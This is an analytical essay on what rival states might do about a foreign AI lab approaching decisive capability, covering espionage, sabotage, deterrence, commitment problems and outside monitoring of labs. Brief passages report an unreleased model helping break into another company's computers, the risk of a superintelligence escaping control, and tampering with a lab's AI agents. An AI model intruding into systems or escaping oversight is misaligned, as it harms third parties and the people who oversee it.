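# What rival states can do when a private AI lab abroad nears decisive capability

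## The lab, its host state and its rivals

A few private companies, the leading ones American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Several of them aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all mental work (Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). A company that did so well before everyone else could give its home country a large economic and military lead. Other governments would have to decide what to do about a firm that they don't own, that is outside their jurisdiction and whose progress they can only partly see. Their options range from ordinary spying to bombing a data centre.

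A *lab* here is a private company that develops the most capable AI models. "Private" means only that no state owns it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to the German investors' page *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), but it remains a private lab in this sense. The *host state* is the state where the lab operates and whose law governs it. A *rival state* is any other government, even a friendly one, that fears what the lab's success would do to it.

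### What a lab needs, and what it ends up holding

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During a *training run*, software feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks or months. The final numbers are the *model weights*, and everything the model can do depends on them.

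The work takes large numbers of specialised chips, and Taiwan is central to making them. The chips need electricity and cooling on an industrial scale, so they sit in large buildings that nobody can hide from satellites. The lab also needs researchers to design improvements, write tests, look for bugs and decide which ideas go into the next big run. It must also know which data to use, which settings work and which promising ideas have failed. Much of that knowledge exists only in internal code and in people's heads.

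The weights are much easier to move than any of this because they are a computer file, although a huge one. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. A copy doesn't show how to build the next model, though, so methods and people are worth pursuing separately. Some companies release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, so a rival doesn't need to steal them. A rival without the weights can also try *distillation*, which means training its own model on another model's answers.

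### Two disputed ideas

Most of the alarm about labs rests on two predictions, and serious people doubt both.

The first is that AI could bring a *decisive strategic advantage*. Patell and Guest, following a forthcoming work by Coates, define this as the ability to get one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely". A state that used a year's lead in AI to win a trade dispute would have made a real gain, but its advantage would not meet this definition.

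*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of success. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear weapons still deterred an attack on their survival. A state might gain it with an AI-built cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure all at once. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the adversaries' nuclear deterrent, perhaps because AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or had made missile defence work.

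The political scientist James Fearon thinks the second outcome very unlikely. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI will provide neither a reliable disarming first strike nor a perfect defence. The attacker would have to get an enormously complex operation right the first time, with no realistic rehearsal, while the defender used decoys, moved its weapons at random, cut its systems off from outside networks and found other ways to deliver a warhead. Coates also concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not bring a decisive advantage. Their case looks strong where a nuclear power has time to adapt. It offers much less reassurance to a state with no nuclear weapons, and it does not rule out subnuclear dominance, which would still be bad for the state subjected to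 it.

The other prediction concerns speed. An *intelligence recursion* is AI research done by AI systems without human involvement, with each generation building the next. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers. In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human pace, so 10,000 copies would nominally do the work of a million researchers. They then consider a speed-up of only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

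Most of the disagreement is about the gap between a million and ten. Researchers, human or artificial, have to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips. If chips are the real constraint, a vast supply of artificial researchers would mostly be waiting for the same machines, but the loop could run fast if better ideas can substitute for chips. Nobody has tested this at scale, and even Hendrycks and colleagues expect an "intelligence explosion" only if the gains don't level off quickly.

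### Where the labs stand in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the capabilities index kept by the research institute Epoch AI (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Both companies are American, as are Google, Meta and xAI, which also train large models. Hong gave six models, including the two leaders, real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

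China is the only country besides the United States with labs near the frontier. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* describes businesses that use cheap open-weight Chinese models for some of their work because they don't always need the most advanced system. This is evidence that Chinese models are useful and cheap, but it doesn't show that Chinese labs match American ones at the frontier.

The leading labs' statements about using AI to do their own research matter most here, because a foreign government will use them to judge how close recursive self-improvement might be. On 6 September OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do clearly specified pieces of research "under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person "a few days". The company hopes to have an automated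 AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It also conceded that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents (AI programs that work through a job step by step) had completed successfully. Two days later Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that the company's chief scientist was hoping for a slowdown.

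Anthropic said on 17 September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure deserves some caution because humans still supervise this work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Anthropic has also found no sustained doubling of its pace.

Those two statements can both be true because doing a quarter of the work with AI falls well short of doubling the speed. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and changed nothing else. The other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would run 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of all the work instantly. This is a simplification, since supervision takes time and Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead.

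OpenAI published an update on 18 November, again under the title *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success rates vary widely by type of task. Agents succeed alone 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one, and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Given these figures, the September claim about tasks of "a few days" depends heavily on the qualifier "under human direction".

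The Argentine news site Infobae, in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), also reports from the update that part of the gain may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. It adds that the staff who handle the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea behind September's GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

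*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which describes that newer model as the company's first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This description does not rule out that an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

This may have made progress somewhat faster. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's in-house version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about a sixth higher, but the two cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

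No intelligence recursion, by the strict definition, is publicly known to be under way. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. They also found that labs do not systematically report how much of their research AI performs or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. OpenAI asks readers not to take its reports as a sign that it intends to pursue full self-improvement, but a foreign intelligence service has no particular reason to follow that request.

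### Four kinds of rival

China is the United States' near-peer in AI. It has its own labs, engineers and chips, so it could use stolen weights or methods, and it could also hope to catch up on its own. But its data centres could be sabotaged too, which gives it a reason to hesitate before making sabotage normal by attacking American ones.

Russia is a nuclear power with weak AI. Stolen model weights would help it less than they would help a stronger AI power, because it has fewer chips to run them on and little prospect of building the next model itself. Its standing in the world depends heavily on its nuclear arsenal, and a claim that AI might one day find submarines undermines confidence in that arsenal. Russia therefore has more to gain from stopping a lab than from stealing its model.

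A regional power such as Iran has neither a leading lab nor, so far, a nuclear deterrent. It may worry less about the global balance of power than about a neighbour getting privileged access to the lab's models. Its military reach is mostly local, so it matters most when a lab has data centres nearby.

The host's allies, such as Britain, Germany or Japan, don't expect an invasion, but they may fear reliance on a foreign company that could cut off access or raise its prices, or an accident that spreads across borders. Allies do spy on one another, but an ally caught wrecking an American data centre would lose the protection it depends on, so it will mostly use diplomacy.

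### The options

| Option | What the rival does | How openly |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Learns what the lab is building and how far it has got | Secret |
| Theft | Copies weights, code or written methods | Secret, though traces may remain |
| Recruitment | Hires the lab's researchers, or pays them to pass on what they know | Partly visible |
| Covert sabotage | Spoils a training run or equipment and hides its part in the failure | Damage may show, culprit hidden |
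| Open cyberattack | Disables the lab's computers and accepts the blame | Visible |
| Physical attack | Destroys chips, buildings or power supply | Unmistakable |
| Diplomatic pressure | Uses offers, sanctions or threats to make the host restrain the lab | Known to the host, often public |

Diplomatic pressure comes last, though it is far milder than an attack, because it can't work unless the host knows who is applying it. Theft and recruitment can help a rival catch up but don't slow the leader, while sabotage and attack slow the leader without improving the rival's own models. A government will therefore lean towards theft if it fears being second, and towards sabotage if it fears anyone reaching decisive capability. The AI agents inside a lab are a target that didn't exist a few years ago. Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents have insider-level access to the lab's most sensitive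 code, data and models, and that tampering with one could subtly influence later models.

### The language of threats

*Preventive action* is taken against a threat expected later, and *pre-emptive action* against an attack that is about to happen. Nearly everything a rival could do to a lab is preventive, since a half-trained model isn't yet hurting anyone. International lawyers accept pre-emption far more readily than prevention.

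*Deterrence* is a threat meant to stop someone from starting something. A "beware of the dog" sign deters a burglar, who loses nothing by walking on. *Compellence* is a threat meant to make someone stop or change what they are already doing, as when a landlord warns a tenant to give up his dog or leave. Compellence is usually harder, because the other side has to give up something it already has, and others can see it give way. Demanding that labs never begin a full recursion would still be deterrence, but demanding that they stop using AI agents in research would be compellence, because they already use them every day.

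Deterrence can work by *denial*, which makes an act likely to fail, or by *punishment*, which threatens harm in return even if the act succeeds. A good lock deters a bicycle thief by denial, and the prospect of a fine deters him by punishment. The host and its rival can each use both methods. The host, for example, can harden its data centres or threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds a third approach, reassuring the rival so that it sees less need to attack. He also notes that punishment is weaker against covert attacks, because the host may not know whom to punish.

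A rival can threaten to make the lab's project fail. Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy on that threat. They use the term *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM) for a condition in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt. They want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance.

Such a threat needs a *red line*, a stated act that will bring a response. A red line works when everyone involved can tell that it has been crossed. Over seven months, the share of day-length research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone rose from 13% to 35%, and no single day in that period would have made an obvious line.

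## Why a rival might act instead of waiting

War harms even the winner, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to divide what they are disputing without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes don't, and gave two main answers. The first is that each side has private information about its own strength and determination, and good reason to bluff about it. The second is the *commitment problem*, which arises when a side can't bind itself to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that AI makes both problems worse, especially the commitment problem.

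### A promise that the stronger side can break

An invented example shows how a commitment problem leads to war. Two states dispute something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it and would lose 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. In a year, though, one of them will be strong enough to win nine wars out of ten. That state offers its rival a permanent share of 45 in return for peace and would keep 55 itself. Both would do better than by fighting now.

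The rival should still refuse the offer, because fighting now is worth 40 to it and accepting would leave it with 20 at most. A year later the rising state would be stronger and could expect 80 from a war (90 less its cost of 10), so it would no longer settle for 55. Neither side has misjudged the other or lied, and the rising state may have meant its offer.

Robert Powell worked out the general case in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite as the classic example of a power shift preventing a bargain between fully informed states. In the numbers above, the rival fights because the coming shift of 40 points exceeds the two sides' combined cost of war, which is 20. If the war had cost each side 30, a deal could have held. Nuclear powers face far higher costs, which gives them a reason to tolerate considerable relative decline.

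Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks its word, either by refusing to trade with it or by siding with its enemies. Delaney points out that a decisive strategic advantage would by definition remove that check. Patell and Guest add that reassuring gestures made beforehand are weak evidence of good intentions. A state heading for such an advantage wants to avoid an attack whatever its intentions, so one with bad intentions would make the same gestures and wait until it had the advantage. Intentions can also change, either because new people take office or because those already in office find that nobody can resist them any more.

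In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro give commitment problems a narrower role. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm, which the threat of attack can deter. If rivals could see every investment, nobody would need to fight. But a state that can hide its investments may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and the rivals, knowing this, may attack without proof that it has started. Debs and Monteiro use this argument to explain the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit a state that wasn't arming.

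Delaney notes that satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms run inside it, and a lab may keep its best models to itself for months. A rival may therefore have to guess how capable the lab's AI is when deciding whether to act.

### Possibility, progress and intent

According to Patell and Guest, a foreign government may be unsure whether AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would use one to "trample" the rival, by which they mean threatening its survival as a state.

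Informed people disagree sharply about whether such an advantage is possible. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country that alone develops superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work, could gain one. A reader who had also looked into the question put the chance below 10%. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies at war adapt quickly, so even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories and would still face the obstacles that keep great powers from decisively beating each other today. Leaders who accepted this argument would feel less pressure to attack early.

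Fearon may well be right that hidden submarines would survive a disarming strike, but a leader who doesn't believe it may attack anyway. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology. The fear that a rival is about to become capable of a disarming strike could set off a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. An American lab could therefore be at risk if the Russian president's advisers think the submarines would not survive.

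A rival can underestimate AI progress as well as overestimate it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will scale up to artificial superintelligence (ASI). If they are wrong, China could find out late. Delaney expects that China would still have time to notice if capability rose over months or years, unless a sudden breakthrough caused a jump.

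Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Mueller, thinks the long, unclear period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work) is the dangerous one, because governments then have the most opportunity to misjudge each other. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, objects that racing already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right, since a faster race may shorten the unclear period but make accidents more likely.

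Intent is the hardest to judge because it concerns a future government with powers that no government has had. Delaney observes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as threatening its core interests, so Beijing has grounds for suspicion. But even a dominant United States might find that overthrowing China's government wasn't worth it. The effort would draw resources away from a booming economy and destroy profitable trade, and a few surviving Chinese warheads would put American cities at risk. Patell and Guest also point out that the American advantage might not last. A rival that expected to catch up within five years would need American goodwill only until then.

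### When acting pays

A government can combine these doubts in a simple rule. It should act if

(fall in the probability of disaster) × (loss if disaster comes) > cost of acting.

A hypothetical rival sees a 50% chance that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage. If it can, the rival sees a 40% chance that the lab's host state will gain that advantage, and if the host does, a 30% chance that it will use the advantage to destroy the rival. The risk of disaster is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%. If the loss is set at 100 units, the expected loss from doing nothing is 6 units.

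A covert operation that cut the risk by a quarter would reduce the rival's expected loss by 1.5. If the operation itself carried an expected loss of 0.5, including the chance that somebody traces it, the rival should go ahead. A military strike might halve the risk and reduce the expected loss by 3, but if the strike itself carried a loss of 20, it would leave the rival much worse off. With these figures, the strike is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 40%, while the covert operation is worthwhile at any risk above 2%.

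That gap is very large, and better evidence about the lab can't close it alone. If a spy proved beyond doubt that the host was on track, the 40% would become 100% and the overall risk would rise to 15%. The strike would then save 7.5, still well short of its cost. For the overall risk to pass 40%, a government equally confident in all three points would have to put each at about 74%. So this rival would need to change its mind about what AI can do, or about the host's intentions, before it struck. A crisis could cause that change. Delaney remarks that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish.

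The rule leaves out many factors, most of which count against the strike. Most importantly, it assumes a fixed loss of 20, although no attacker can know in advance how severe the retaliation will be. Suppose the strike carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war as bad as the disaster it was meant to prevent. That chance alone would add an expected loss of 5 units, more than the 3 that the strike saves, even if the strike did no other harm. Patell and Guest warn that a government convinced its survival was at stake might still accept the risk of nuclear war, though by this calculation it would need to be very convinced.

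A lab can restart a spoiled training run and its owners can rebuild a data centre, so an attack may postpone the danger without making it much less likely. A year's delay helps the rival only if something useful happens in that year, such as the rival improving its own models or protecting its nuclear forces, or the two governments reaching an agreement. Otherwise, the rival has borne all the consequences of the attack and must decide again whether to attack a lab that is now better protected.

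After a strike, the rival would probably also face an angrier host. Suppose the strike halves the chance that the host is on track, from 40% to 20%, but doubles the chance that a dominant host would destroy its attacker, from 30% to 60%. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6, or 6%, the same as without the strike.

However, the 6% leaves out the risk that a superintelligence escapes its makers' control. Delaney notes that this could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American domination. A rival that took this risk seriously would add it to the 6%. Promises from the host about its intentions wouldn't reduce the risk, because it doesn't depend on whether Washington is friendly.

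### Low odds of war, higher odds of sabotage

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research institute, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked what the approach of AGI would mean for war and peace, setting aside whether AGI is technically close. They identified variables that push states towards preventive attack and applied them to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

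Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in power
- how effective the available preventive strategies would be
- what those strategies would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether that means war or the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger.

These variables correspond closely to the rule above. The expected shift covers possibility, progress and much of the loss. Effectiveness is how much an attack lowers the probability, and cost means the same in both. The fourth variable is close to intent, but it is broader than Patell and Guest's "trampling", because a state can fear years of bullying without expecting anyone to destroy it.

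According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. The leaders must also think that force would work and wouldn't escalate into a general war that caused the ruin they feared. Burdette and Demelash concede that leaders might gamble on war under those conditions. An attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind can still hope to catch up, or if data centres are dispersed and hardened, because an attack is then less likely to succeed.

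Whether a rival acts depends on more than whether its leaders believe AI will transform the world. That belief changes two or three of the numbers in the rule, but not how much damage a war would do. A leader who is entirely convinced could still hold back because an attack wouldn't work or because the other side has nuclear weapons. Clark therefore goes too far in concluding that the future of conflict over AI comes down to whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that the technology will be transformative.

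The study's most surprising finding, in the version RAND published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, is that preventive attacks appear relatively more likely to be made to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The likelier attacker is therefore the country that already has AGI, rather than a country that is behind. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI no longer has to guess whether it is possible, and may have new means of attack. This is mildly reassuring for an American lab that leads the field, but less so for a Chinese lab in second place.

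Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would probably carry out the sabotage that MAIM relies on, partly because it is relatively easy. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and RAND's study at the low end.

The two camps disagree less than that suggests, because they are mostly estimating different things. Burdette and Demelash's low figure is for war, while Hendrycks and colleagues consider a range of measures that begins with covert sabotage and cyberattack. In the invented example, the same government with the same fears would launch a covert operation at a 2% risk but a strike only above 40%. War can therefore be improbable while sabotage is fairly likely. The camps still disagree about whether covert sabotage would do enough damage to matter, and whether a rival that found it didn't would go further or give up.

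Delaney estimates the probability of each step in that chain of events. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The first two alone imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese interference, which is far closer to the view of Hendrycks and colleagues than to RAND's. These estimates are one researcher's hunches, and he concedes that they aren't fully independent, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to retaliate forcefully.

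*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In the model, cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

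Root then adds AI-built "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each makes the situation less stable, even repeated rounds, which usually help cooperation in games like this by letting players punish a cheat next time. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The model is useful for showing which assumptions change the outcome, but it can't show how likely sabotage is, because a prisoner's dilemma makes betrayal the better choice from the start.

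Games with human players are another source of evidence. In *Intelligence Rising*, participants play governments and other leading actors in the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes resort to military action to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers say that this concern has grown over time. The players' decisions kill no one, and the game assumes that such AI can exist, which a real government would doubt. Still, the players chose force without a theorist having built that choice into their payoffs.

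### An ally, Russia and China

The rule gives very different answers for different rivals, even when they are looking at the same lab.

A British or Japanese government would see almost no chance of the United States destroying it, so its main worry would be dependence on an American company. Suppose it saw a 20% chance of being cut off or overcharged, and rated that loss at 5 on the scale where destruction is 100. Its expected loss would be 1. A covert operation that cut the risk by a quarter would save 0.25, half the loss that the earlier example assigned to the operation itself. In practice, the risk to the alliance would make the operation much more damaging than that. Negotiating guaranteed access or building a modest alternative at home would be a far better use of the government's money.

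Russia has little hope of competing in AI, and Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to attack. But it isn't clear that attacking first is Russia's best move. Russia has less use for a delay than China does, since six months does little for a country without a leading lab. Russia could still benefit by spending the time on the nuclear countermeasures that Fearon describes, or if a political change in Washington ended the race, but it could have most of the countermeasures without attacking anyone. It can also wait for China to act, since sabotage by either country would slow the lab for both.

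China has the most options, but Delaney lists strong reasons for it to avoid the harsher ones. Attacks on American soil could bring fierce retaliation, and no two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war. Missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are also far outside current norms, although cyberattacks aren't. Above all, China may expect to stay close behind the United States. If AI improves fairly slowly, or if China can still copy American models late in the race, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate other countries.

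Catching up has a large advantage over sabotage because China wants to do it anyway. If a strong Chinese AI programme cut the 6% risk by a third, it would save 2 units, compared with 1.5 for the covert operation. The programme also pays for itself in ordinary commerce and gives the United States no reason to retaliate. The weak point is chips, because, as Delaney notes, China's disadvantage in computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models.

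Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the decision to race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives the winner's payoff, while the other benefits from adopting that AGI. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying. When the risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

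This basic version of the model doesn't include sabotage, so we can't use it to compare sabotage with catching up. But it helps show how the choice depends on *B*, the loser's payoff from the winner's AGI. Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, so the loser still gains something. A country that believes this can accept second place, but one that expects second place to end its independence faces a hugely negative *B* and has reason to consider options outside the model.

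China could sabotage American labs while pushing its own ahead. In theory this is the best use of a delay, because the follower can close the gap while the leader is held back. Delaney thinks it would also be likely to make the United States escalate, since it would look like a bid for dominance. He expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown.

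Catching up is a gamble because of timing. An attack is useful only before the leader's advantage becomes decisive, but a country trying to catch up may not know it has failed until the gap is already widening quickly. By then its own programme is no longer reducing the risk, it believes the danger is much greater, and it has very little time left in which force could still work. A government that had sensibly waited for years could therefore face the strongest pressure to attack shortly before the leader's advantage becomes decisive.

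## What a rival can know about a lab's progress

A government that plans to wait until the last useful moment to act has to know when that moment is. From outside, it can learn a good deal about how much computing power a lab has, but much less about what the lab does with it. For that, it depends on spies or on what the lab chooses to publish.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI's *data centers* lists 96 AI sites whose computers alone can draw a total of 15.1 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. The largest site by power, at 1.037 gigawatts, is Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, which is also listed under Anthropic's name.

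Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts measure data centers using satellite images, building permits and company statements. They look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then count the cooling units and fans. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts can roughly estimate a site's power from its cooling, and its number of chips from its power. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts misidentified the type of cooling and got an absurd estimate of 1.5 GW.

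Epoch AI estimates that its Frontier Data Centers Hub covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be between 30% and 78%. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the share at about 15% when the project began with 13 American sites. An intelligence service with its own satellites and informants should be able to cover more.

The method works on Chinese sites too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computing power of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site by computing power, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

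Construction gives early warning, since even the fastest large sites take many months to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years. A rival can use a new site to estimate roughly how large a training run the lab could attempt and when it could start, but can't tell from the site whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Sometimes Epoch can't establish which lab uses a building, because rental deals are often secret.

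Chip purchases have the same weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. But the owner is often a cloud provider, and a large order from Microsoft or Amazon doesn't reveal which lab will use the chips.

Hiring is harder to interpret. Recruiting cybersecurity experts reveals something about a lab's plans, but a recruitment freeze could mean either trouble or success, because a lab may hire fewer people as its AI agents take over more of the research.

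A released model is the best evidence of a lab's capability, because a rival can buy access and test the capabilities that matter to it. The results show at least how much the lab can do, but outsiders are finding this harder to measure. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) describes how labs now open their strongest models first to users they trust. Google gave selected cybersecurity workers the first access to Gemini 4 Argon, and published the test results itself.

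### What stays inside the lab

On 22 November OpenAI published the "log-perplexity" of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that labs normally guard such figures as trade secrets. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began solving long-standing mathematical problems. OpenAI conceded that competitors would now have a clearer idea of where it stands.

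A foreign government that watched only a lab's perplexity score could still miss most of the lab's progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they are almost three years apart. The score covers only pretraining, the first stage, and most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages, which taught models to reason.

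Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, since the test text is OpenAI's own code. Even OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will appear as the score falls further, so a spy who stole next year's score couldn't tell from it which abilities the model had.

Automated research is even harder to observe. Labs publish figures on it, but those figures are self-reported. Baker and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a developer can delay an AI system's effects on wider society by using it only for internal work such as AI research. An intelligence recursion could therefore begin without any obvious change outside the lab.

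### Six weeks with Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview shows how such a gap can arise. Anthropic's staff could use a first early version from 24 February 2026. The company published its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, 42 days later, on 7 April. Even then it did not release the model to the public, and only about 50 partner organisations got access, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*

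R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reports that Mythos scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 53.4% for Anthropic's previous best model and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A rival that judged Anthropic by its released models would have missed this large jump for six weeks.

A spy inside the lab might have left a rival worse informed. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's admission that several claims staff made in the first weeks about major research contributions by Mythos didn't hold up. An informant who passed on the office talk in March would have told his government that AI was already making breakthroughs by itself. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human researchers, but considers the best evidence for this too sensitive to publish.

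Forty-two days may not matter much if turning a model into military power takes a year. However, that count excludes the training that came before, and Anthropic chose when the period ended.

Anthropic has no plans to release a later, stronger model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using this model "heavily" when it disclosed the model's existence on 14 August. The disclosure came in a risk report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A model that staff start using just after one report could therefore go unmentioned for half a year. Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

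OpenAI has disclosed unreleased models in less orderly ways, and a rival can't count on such disclosures coming on time. In July it had to explain that one of these models had helped break into the computers of another company, Hugging Face (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*). In September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), it revealed a model more powerful than Astra by announcing a mathematical proof.

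### Is a company easier to read than a state?

Unlike a secret state programme, a private lab has to show customers what its models can do. It also needs investors, who want to hear about progress and can sue a listed company that misleads them.

Some labs publish more than they must. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found that the company's August report contained much new and sometimes alarming information it didn't have to disclose. thezvi found this reassuring, on the assumption that Anthropic hadn't left out the worst. Outsiders occasionally check labs' claims. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 rates the risk from the model's ability to do AI research as low, and cites findings consistent with that rating from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

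A lab decides what to leave out when it reports on its models. Anthropic gives the unredacted text of a risk report on Mythos only to its technical staff and some outside reviewers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew more powerful, and that the US federal government did not require them to be transparent.

A lab also has reasons to exaggerate. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful". R&D World suspects that a shortage of chips also influenced Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. A foreign analyst who hears that a model is too dangerous to release therefore has at least three possible explanations: real danger, marketing and a lack of chips.

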